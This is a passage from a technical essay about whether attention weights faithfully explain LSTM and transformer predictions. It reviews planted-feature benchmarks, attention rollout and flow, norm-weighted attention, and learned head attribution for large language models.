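| LRP | 99.9 | 99.3 | −99.3 |
| Occlusion | 99.8 | 25.4 | −69.0 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.9 | 49.4 | −50.0 |

Occlusion is similar to leave-one-out importance, one of the two measures that Jain and Wallace compared with attention. In subtraction, occlusion gave about three quarters of the credit to numbers that don't affect the correct answer. Arras and colleagues suspect that the LSTMs became unreliable when a number was missing, because every training sequence had contained two numbers. If so, occlusion correctly measured how the LSTMs responded to an unfamiliar sequence, but that response didn't show how they handled a normal one. Jain and Wallace deleted words instead of replacing them with zeros, and their LSTMs had seen texts of many lengths, so leave-one-out importance may be less distorted in their experiments.

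Arras and colleagues did not test attention. They describe their test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method on harder tasks. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) supports this caution by showing that, on the same kind of arithmetic, this version of LRP gave worse results when the LSTM had more memory cells.

### Hybrid documents and verb agreement

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, used more ordinary text. They shuffled the sentences of a test set and joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents. If a classifier decides that such a document is about electronics, the most important word should come from a sentence originally from an electronics post.

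Their other test uses sentences from Wikipedia. An LSTM reads the words before a verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. If the words are "the link provided by the editor above" and the verb is "encourages", the most important word should be the subject, "link".

The table shows the percentage of cases in which the top-ranked word met these expectations for LSTMs. The agreement column covers correct predictions only. LIMSSE, which Poerner and colleagues introduced, fits a linear model to the LSTM's outputs on short passages from the text.

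| Method | Yelp hybrids | 20 Newsgroups hybrids | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 67 | 25 | 63 |
| Gradient × embedding | 81 | 59 | 73 |
| Deleting the word | 85 | 54 | 79 |
| LRP | 91 | 79 | 86 |
| LIMSSE | 93 | 83 | 67 |
| Random word | 70 | 22 | 27 |

Gradient × embedding is, apart from its sign, the gradient measure that Jain and Wallace compared with attention. On newsgroup hybrids, its top word came from the wrong kind of post 41% of the time, and measuring importance by deleting words did slightly worse. Attention's low agreement with these two measures is therefore weaker evidence against it than it would be if the measures were reliable.

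However, Poerner and colleagues acknowledge that this ground truth has exceptions. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and "few" is a good sign of a plural verb even though it isn't the subject. They also infer from the data which words the LSTM must have used, without checking this separately. They argue that the scores are still good for comparing methods, which is reasonable as long as the exceptions don't favour one method.

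The tests do avoid relying on a reader's opinion of which words should matter. In the newsgroup data, 11 of the 13 occurrences of the surname "Kolstad" are in electronics posts, so a classifier probably learns it as a sign of electronics. LRP highlighted the name in one post, but the human annotator had not marked it. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes the opposite danger, confirmation bias, in which people accept a heatmap because it highlights what they would have used themselves.

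Poerner and colleagues left attention out because it belongs to particular architectures and may not be available for every task.

### Checking that a model uses the planted feature

*On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (2022) says the intuition behind attention is that the output depends on a small but unknown part of the input. An experimenter who plants a feature knows which part that is only if the model uses the feature. A model may ignore a planted feature that predicts the label perfectly if something else in the data also predicts the label.

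Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, raise this objection against earlier image benchmarks, such as Yang and Kim's *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), which combines objects with background scenes. If the background alone predicts the label, a model may never need the object, even if the object also predicts it. In another benchmark, where each dog or bird appeared against a background that matched it, Zhou and colleagues found that a model could be accurate using either the animal or the background alone.

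They solve this by making the rest of the input less useful. They keep each original label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then plant a feature that matches the new label. With two classes, a model's expected accuracy without the planted feature is at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. At $r = 0.5$ the labels are random, so everything except the planted feature is useless. A model that then classifies 97% of 1,000 test texts correctly must be using the feature, because the probability of doing so by chance is practically zero.

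Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, kept the original labels on the real texts and added 20% more examples with planted tokens. The team included Filippova, who had argued with Bastings that developers should use saliency methods instead of attention. They tested three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token.** One new token means negative and another means positive.
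- **Token in context.** These tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

They required a model trained on the mixed data to classify nearly all the planted test examples correctly, and a model trained only on the original data to do no better than chance on them. The BiLSTMs trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.8%, and those trained on the original data scored 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points. These results show that the planted tokens decided the predictions, although other words may still have changed the probabilities slightly.

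The table gives the average share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top. The values are for SST, IMDB and a dataset of toxic comments, in that order.

| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, size of the gradient | 0.95 / 1.00 / 0.37 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.51 / 0.52 / 0.56 |
| BiLSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.76 / 0.35 / 0.68 | 0.92 / 0.81 / 0.88 |
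| BiLSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.72 / 0.67 / 0.95 | 0.83 / 0.80 / 0.95 |
| BiLSTM, LIME | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.66 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.80 / 0.66 |
| BERT, size of the gradient | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.96 / 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.29 / 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.35 / 0.43 | 0.31 / 0.50 / 0.47 |

Gradient × input found all of the single tokens in the BiLSTMs but only about a third of the tokens in context on IMDB. It did poorly on BERT, where the size of the gradient worked best. Each result comes from one training run, so small differences mean little, but the reversal between BiLSTM and BERT is too large to dismiss. Bastings and colleagues did not test attention, citing the earlier position paper as the reason.

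### Attention on planted articles

Zhou and colleagues tested attention in a BiLSTM that closely follows Wiegreffe and Pinter's. They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The model classified more than 97% of the test reviews correctly, so it must have used the articles. If attention weights showed which words the model relied on, nearly all the attention should have fallen on articles. But articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention.

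In two further datasets, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. In the other half, the articles were either all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. Zhou and colleagues trained 11 models on each of the three datasets, all with an accuracy above 97%. The table shows the average percentage of attention on each group of words, with the group's share of all words in brackets. The figures for uninformative articles in the last row are 100% minus the sum of the other groups.

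| Which articles match the label | Informative articles | Uninformative articles | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3 (7.9) | none | 89.7 (92.1) |
| First half only | 15.9 (4.1) | 5.9 (3.8) | 78.2 (92.1) |
| Second half only | 12.0 (3.8) | 12.6 (4.1) | 75.4 (92.1) |

Attention varied widely between training runs, which the averages don't show. When only the first half was informative, the standard deviation of attention to the informative articles was 25.7 points, and one model attended to them almost exclusively. Someone who had trained only that model would have thought attention worked perfectly. In the last dataset, the uninformative articles received slightly more attention than the informative ones.

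Zhou and colleagues also tested models that select some words and predict from those alone. When all articles were informative, these models selected articles almost perfectly, except for one model that tended to choose the first few words of a review. When only half the articles were informative, the models still selected almost only articles, but some of these were uninformative.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that attention can hardly be used to find out which features a model relies on, and they consider the dispute settled at least for their modified data. Their conclusion is right for the words, but they measured how much attention fell on each word and did not test whether the attended hidden states mattered to the prediction.

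### One planted word in a BiLSTM

A small BiLSTM with weights set by hand, following Hao, can rely entirely on a word that receives almost no attention. An experimenter could label restaurant reviews by tossing a coin, then insert "blick" at a random place in each review labeled positive and "dax" in each one labeled negative.

The forward LSTM has a unit that stores 1 when it reaches "blick" or −1 when it reaches "dax" and keeps that value until the end. The backward LSTM has a unit that does the same in the other direction. Another forward unit responds only to a full stop. A stored 1 appears in the hidden state as tanh(1), or 0.76. The output layer adds the two signals and multiplies the sum by 5, and the attention score is 6 times the full-stop entry. For "soup blick was cold" and a full stop, the network computes:

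| Word | Forward signal | Backward signal | Full-stop entry | Attention weight | Token logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.01 | 3.81 |
| blick | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.01 | 7.62 |
| was | 0.76 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 3.81 |
| cold | 0.76 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 3.81 |
| full stop | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 3.81 |

The attention-weighted average of the token logits is 3.85, so the probability of a positive label is 0.98. Replacing "blick" with "dax" changes the sign of every token logit, and the probability becomes 0.02. The network classifies every review correctly, regardless of what the review says about the soup, while placing about 1% of its attention on the planted word.

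| Change | Probability of a positive label |
|---|---|
| None | 0.98 |
| Delete "blick" | 0.50 |
| Replace "blick" with "dax" | 0.02 |
| Delete the full stop | 0.99 |
| Erase the hidden state at "blick" | 0.98 |
| Erase the hidden state at the full stop | 0.99 |

The data determine what the label depends on. Here, only the planted word carries information about the label, and the experimenter knows this before training any model.

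The planted word is also *what the model depends on*, and deleting or replacing the word confirms this. For an accurate model, the answers to these two questions have to agree, because the coin toss made every other word useless for predicting the label.

The model *reads the information* mostly at the full stop. The hidden state there supplies 95% of the logit, in line with its attention weight. The prediction does not depend on this state, though, because every other state carries the same answer. If the signal reached only the state at the full stop, the heatmap would look the same, but erasing that state would lower the probability to 0.50.

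One possible explanation for Zhou and colleagues' results is that their BiLSTMs carried the evidence from the articles into other states. They could have tested this by calculating the token logits or erasing states. The same planted articles would be a good test of Tutek and Šnajder's tied models, since tying is supposed to keep evidence at the word it came from.

### Attention without mixing

Attention can miss the planted evidence even when information never moves between positions. *Is Attention Interpretation?* (Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez, 2022) tested additive attention on unordered sets of 250 items, with no text and no LSTM. The model encodes each item separately, so an attention weight on a vector is also a weight on one item.

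In the simplest task, a set is positive if it contains at least one key item. The other two tasks have two kinds of key item. In one, a set is positive if it contains both kinds, and in the other, if it contains exactly one kind. Haab and colleagues measured how well the attention weights separated key items from the rest in positive sets, using the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is what guessing would score. The table gives averages over five model configurations, each trained 100 times.

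| Items | At least one key item | Both kinds | Exactly one kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial vectors of four numbers | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Cells from breast tumours | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Attention usually contained some information about which items were key, but classification accuracy was a poor guide to how much. In the simplest task with artificial vectors, every model reached 100% validation accuracy, yet the best and worst runs of one configuration differed by 0.74 in how well attention identified the key items.

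Haab and colleagues recommend averaging the attention of several models. Averaging over 20 models from different configurations reduced the share of cases scoring 0.65 or below from 5.3% to 0% in the simplest task with artificial vectors, and from 69.3% to 15.3% when a positive set needed both kinds. Averaging may help a biologist who wants to know which cells are linked to a disease, but it doesn't help explain one model's prediction, because the averaged weights don't describe what any single model did.

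These scores also measure what the label depends on. In the simplest task, key items and others were equally likely, so a positive set could have more than a hundred key items. A model could probably classify such a set from a plain average of all its items. Haab and colleagues found that models with poor scores spread their attention almost evenly over much of the data. Evenly spread attention may accurately describe a model that uses all the items about equally.

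### From built cases to ordinary text

Developers commonly check heatmaps for suspicious words, but the failures on planted data show that finding none does not rule out a learned shortcut, even in an accurate BiLSTM. Zhou and colleagues trained accurate BiLSTMs that had learned shortcuts their heatmaps did not highlight. Because this result is a counterexample, it holds even if ordinary reviews do not resemble the modified ones.

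The beer review test does not establish how often attention hides the evidence in ordinary text. Articles appear throughout a beer review, so a BiLSTM has many chances to pick up the signal and probably does not need selective attention. LSTMs depended most on their attention weights when the evidence was concentrated in a few places in a long text, as in the positive Diabetes summaries. Planting one token in a 2,000-token summary would be a fairer test of attention under those conditions.

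A good score on a constructed case is weaker evidence of how a method will perform elsewhere than a bad score is. Gradient × input scored perfectly on single planted tokens and much worse on tokens in context, even though both tests used the same kind of BiLSTM trained on the same reviews. A method may also do well because the constructed network is unusually simple, as the results with additional memory cells suggest.

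Bastings and colleagues add planted examples to real data because findings from entirely artificial data or hand-written networks may not hold for real datasets. Their mixed data are more realistic, but the ground truth covers only the texts with planted tokens, so we still don't know which words the same BiLSTM relied on in an ordinary review.

The answer also becomes less definite as the rest of the text becomes more useful. Suppose Zhou and colleagues' procedure keeps 80% of the original labels, and the planted feature still matches the new label perfectly. A model that uses both kinds of evidence is 100% accurate. The planted feature alone would also allow 100%, the original text alone at most 80%, and guessing 50%. The Shapley value averages what each source of evidence adds over the two possible orders:

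$$\text{planted feature: } \tfrac{1}{2}[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 0.8)] = 0.35, \qquad \text{original text: } \tfrac{1}{2}[(0.8 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)] = 0.15$$

The planted feature gets at least 70% of the credit, and more if the model relies less on the original text. In general, its share for a perfect model with $r \ge 0.5$ is at least $1.5 - r$. This minimum is 100% with random labels but only 50% with all the original labels intact, so in the second case any share from 50% to 100% is acceptable. Ordinary text is like the second case, since many words predict the label. An exact answer requires removing the overlapping evidence that makes real predictions hard to explain.

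Built cases are most relevant to a developer looking for a particular kind of shortcut. Bastings and colleagues cite studies in which BERT models trained on IMDB largely ignored the rest of the review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". A planted token sequence closely imitates that problem. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers first train models that are guaranteed to use a known feature and check whether their explanation method finds it. Testing attention in a BiLSTM this way takes more than one such model, because the share of attention on the informative articles varied so much between training runs.

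## Do the LSTM findings hold for other attention models?

Bastings and Filippova point out that the LSTM classifiers in the dispute have a single attention mechanism. A transformer has multiple layers, and each layer runs several attention mechanisms, called heads, in parallel. Within a head, each position has its own weights over the positions in the text. BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a text of 122 tokens produces about 2.1 million attention weights, compared with 122 in an LSTM classifier. Anyone who wants one heatmap of the words has to select or combine these weights.

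Transformers also have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. A word's information can therefore pass through the layers at its own position even if no head attends to it. In 2022, Bibal and colleagues found that few studies of attention as explanation had examined models with multiple heads, and called for more such studies.

### Which parts of the argument survive

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of one head at position $i$ as

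$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ from the layer below, and $W^V$, $b^V$ and $W^O$ are trained parameters. This is an exact weighted sum, like the context vector in an LSTM classifier. The classifier's output layer acts directly on that vector, so the prediction splits exactly into token logits. In a transformer, the sum is added to the outputs of the other heads and the residual connection, then passes through a nonlinear network and usually more attention layers. The prediction therefore no longer splits exactly, and the limit that the split placed on how far new weights can move a prediction no longer applies. Changing the weights in one layer can also change the weights in every later layer.

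The problem of mixed representations remains in transformers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. The model adds a summary token to the text and predicts from that token's final vector. The rank correlation between the summary token's attention weights and the effect of blanking out each word was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. In the examples they plotted, the weights above the third layer were almost uniform. Abnar and Zuidema suggest that the vectors in higher layers may all carry similar information, much as the hidden states of an LSTM do.

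Transformer attention weights also have no sign. Liu and colleagues tested LXMERT, a transformer that answers questions about images. In about 40% of cases, removing the most heavily weighted inputs made the model more confident.

Different attention weights can also give the same output in a transformer. According to Bibal and colleagues, Brunner and others showed in 2020 that a transformer's attention weights split into two parts, only one of which affects the output. In a long text, a head adds up more vectors than each vector has entries, so some changes to the weights cancel out exactly. Jain and Wallace had to search for weights that left an LSTM's prediction almost unchanged, but for a single transformer head on a long text, by linear algebra, such weights always exist.

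### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema tried to trace attention in the higher layers back to the input words. Their first method, attention rollout, averages the weights over the heads in each layer to get a matrix $W_\ell$, then mixes it equally with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection. It multiplies the resulting matrices from the bottom layer upwards:

$$A_\ell = 0.5\,W_\ell + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde{A}_\ell = A_\ell\,\tilde{A}_{\ell-1}, \qquad \tilde{A}_1 = A_1$$

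Each entry of $\tilde{A}_\ell$ is the sum of the strengths of all paths from an input word to a position in layer $\ell$, where a path's strength is the product of the weights along it.

Their second method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the largest possible flow between the two points. The flow along any path is therefore limited by the smallest weight on it.

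Suppose a two-layer transformer processes "dull film" and a summary token. In the first layer, "film" puts 0.8 of its attention on "dull" and 0.2 on itself, while "dull" and the summary token attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the summary token puts 0.2 of its attention on "dull" and 0.8 on "film".

| Method | dull | film | Summary token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
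| Rollout | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Flow | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The last layer highlights "film", but the vector at "film" already contains information from "dull". Both corrections rank "dull" above "film". The summary token keeps half of the rollout weight because of the residual connection.

The next table gives rank correlations between the summary token's scores in the last layer and other measures of importance. The first two rows are for the verb task, and the third is for DistilBERT on SST.

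| Model and comparison | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb task, blanking out words | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb task, gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT, gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout matched the effects of blanking out words much better than the last layer's raw attention did. However, the first layer's raw attention already reached 0.69 on this comparison, so following the weights through all six layers was almost no better than using the first layer alone. On DistilBERT, neither correction agreed with gradients to any useful degree.

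Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, criticise this evaluation because it did not include a benchmark whose answers were independent of the network. The evaluation instead judged one explanation method by another. They left attention flow out of their own experiments because it was too slow. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling a text's length multiplies the computation by 16 for flow and by four for rollout.

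Attention flow has one theoretical result in its favour. Bibal and colleagues report that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proved in 2021 that attention flows are Shapley values, while raw attention weights are not. But these Shapley values divide up the flow through the attention weights, not the model's prediction, so the proof does not show that attention flow is faithful.

Rollout also makes the strong assumption that half of the information at every position comes from the residual connection and half from attention. It leaves out $f(x_j)$ and the nonlinear networks. The result is never negative and is the same for every class, so it can't show which words supported a label and which opposed it. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because of their simplifying assumptions. They also warn that rollout and flow favour the first words of a text in decoders, the kind of transformer behind most large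 language models. In a decoder, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the first words have more chances to receive attention. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for this before using either method.

### Weighting by vector norm

Kobayashi and colleagues addressed the part that rollout omits. They replaced the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ with the length of the vector that the head actually adds:

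$$\lVert \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)\rVert = \alpha_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$$

A position with a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08. A position with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 1 contributes one of length 0.2, so it has more influence on the sum despite its smaller weight.

Kobayashi and colleagues compared BERT's attention weights with the lengths of the vectors they multiply, using 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Earlier work had found large weights on punctuation and on a special marker that separates the two paragraphs, yet changing the marker's weights hardly affected BERT's predictions of hidden words. The marker's vectors tended to be short where its weights were large. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the marker, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and close to zero for ordinary tokens. BERT's attention heads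 thus seem to put weight on the marker when they have nothing useful to collect.

A large attention weight on punctuation can mean opposite things in different models, even though a heatmap of the weights would look the same. In an LSTM, the state at a full stop may hold the evidence for the whole prediction, so a large weight on it can be accurate. In BERT, a full stop with a large weight often adds little to the attention head's output.

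Kobayashi and colleagues also extracted word alignments from a German–English translation transformer and compared them with alignments made by people. In the best layer, using vector lengths instead of attention weights lowered the error rate from 29.8% to 25.0% when they matched German words to the English word the model had just received, and from 47.7% to 41.4% when they matched them to the English word it was about to produce. Closer agreement with human alignments makes these alignments more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful to the model's computation.

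A vector's length doesn't indicate its direction either, so a long vector may push against the prediction or point in a direction that later layers ignore. Weighting by norm did not fix the sign problem in Liu and colleagues' test on LXMERT, where the share of violations was again about 40%. Multiplying attention by its gradient worked better, though on average it had 14 percentage points more violations in transformers than in the simpler attention models. The input vectors $x_j$ also still contain information from several words, so Kobayashi and colleagues' measure describes one layer's calculation, not the importance of the original words.

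### How researchers use rollout now

Rollout is still widely used, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists it as one of two standard attribution methods for transformers, alongside an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation. Some researchers now state its limits more carefully. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses it to describe how attention spreads information between input features, but explicitly does not claim that it tracks the exact changes in the hidden states. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, says rollout lacks a theoretical justification.

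Recent deletion tests have given mixed results. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested rollout on a small image transformer. Deleting image patches in the order rollout ranked them gave a deletion score of 0.221, compared with 0.480 for a random order (lower is better). Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, was no better than random on the same model, with a score of 0.492. But on MVTec, a second industrial image dataset, a method that masks random parts of the image did better than rollout. For text, *Contrast-CAT* (2025) compares rollout and raw attention with methods based on a model's activations, and reports that its own was consistently better on AG News. Developers who test their own method have an interest in the result, and deletion tests have the weaknesses already described.

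### Large language models

Averaging attention over all the heads treats every head as equally informative. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* cites a 2019 study in which the heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important for the task. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore learn how much to trust each head. Their method, AT2, scores a part $s$ of the prompt by

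$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ puts on $s$, averaged over the generated words. To find the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$, they took 2,000 training examples, removed random parts of each prompt 32 times, and measured how the probability of the model's answer changed. The coefficients are the ones that best predict these changes. Once trained, AT2 needs no further removals to score a new text.

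They tested AT2 on two moderately sized language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and on a small reasoning model. On Phi-3.5-mini, plain averages of attention predicted the effects of removal poorly. AT2 did about as well as methods that remove many parts of each new text, and consistently better than gradients. In one example, when the model answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, AT2 highlighted words related to the answer, while average attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2 was also more than eight times as fast as the backward pass that a gradient requires. Bastings and Filippova had dismissed efficiency as a reason to prefer attention, but efficiency is harder to dismiss for large models, at least when a developer needs enough explanations to justify training AT2.

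This is the strongest recent evidence that attention weights contain usable information about what a model relies on. It does not show that ordinary heatmaps are reliable, because AT2's reliability comes from measured interventions. AT2 also cannot help with the LSTM classifiers in the dispute, because they have only one set of attention weights. It would learn a single coefficient, which could rescale the heatmap or reverse its ranking but not change the ranking in any other way.

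Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove words by blocking attention to them in every layer. This is cleaner than erasing an LSTM's hidden state because the information cannot spread to neighbouring positions first. AT2 still has the limits of defining influence by removal. Its scores are added together, so they cannot represent cases where either of two passages would have been enough. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) describes a similar method for models that reason about images, with up to 1,152 heads as separate features.

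In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya increased the attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in four language models. Two models' predictions did not improve, the third's seemed to get worse, and the fourth's gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these words matter because of the information in their hidden states, not because of how much attention they receive.

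This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. In one of the models, the average weight on such words five tokens back rose only from 0.0113 to 0.0131. Dangal and Shakya did not check whether attention had also shifted at the longer distances where they found no effect. They also changed all the heads at once, so a few heads could still depend heavily on attention to these words.

### One attention mechanism, two results

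Even within one trained model, attention may track importance for some inputs and not for others. In *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, Won (2026) tested this on a fake-voice detector that handles both synthetic speech and replayed recordings of real people. Six groups of acoustic measurements, such as irregularities in pitch, attend over 13 layers of WavLM, a pretrained speech model. The resulting heatmap shows how much each group draws on each layer, and contains no words.

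Won removed one WavLM layer at a time from the attention mechanism and measured how much the detector's error rate rose. For replayed recordings, removing layers with more attention tended to raise the error rate more, with a rank correlation of 0.62 (p = 0.03). For synthetic speech, the correlation was −0.28 (p = 0.35), which is not distinguishable from zero. The heatmap was very stable in both conditions when Won resampled the recordings, so stability does not guarantee that a heatmap is faithful.

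A second experiment suggests a reason for the difference. Removing the attention mechanism's whole output raised the error rate for replayed recordings from 2.00% to 2.76%, but lowered it for synthetic speech from 2.19% to 1.52%. Won concludes that the heatmap is faithful where the detector benefits from attention. This resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that attention can't explain predictions that can be made without it.

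However, the error rate measures whether a layer is useful, while faithfulness concerns whether the detector relies on it. If attention makes the detector worse on synthetic speech, removing a heavily attended layer might lower the error rate because that layer had a strong influence. A faithful heatmap could then produce a negative correlation. To rule this out, Won would have to measure how far the detector's scores move in either direction when each layer is removed.

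The correlations are also imprecise because each rests on only 13 layers. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9 for replayed recordings and from about −0.7 to 0.3 for synthetic speech. Won acknowledges that the number of layers is small and that neighbouring layers may compensate for the one removed. The results come from a single architecture and one training run.

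### LSTM attention in current practice

Won observes that researchers who work on fake voices usually show attention maps without testing them. This still happens with LSTMs too. The 2026 study of Steam game reviews, for example, interprets its BiLSTM's attention without considering token logits. Unlike a transformer, this model still allows the exact split. Its developers could also delete the highlighted words and rerun it to see whether the words, and not just the states, affect the prediction.
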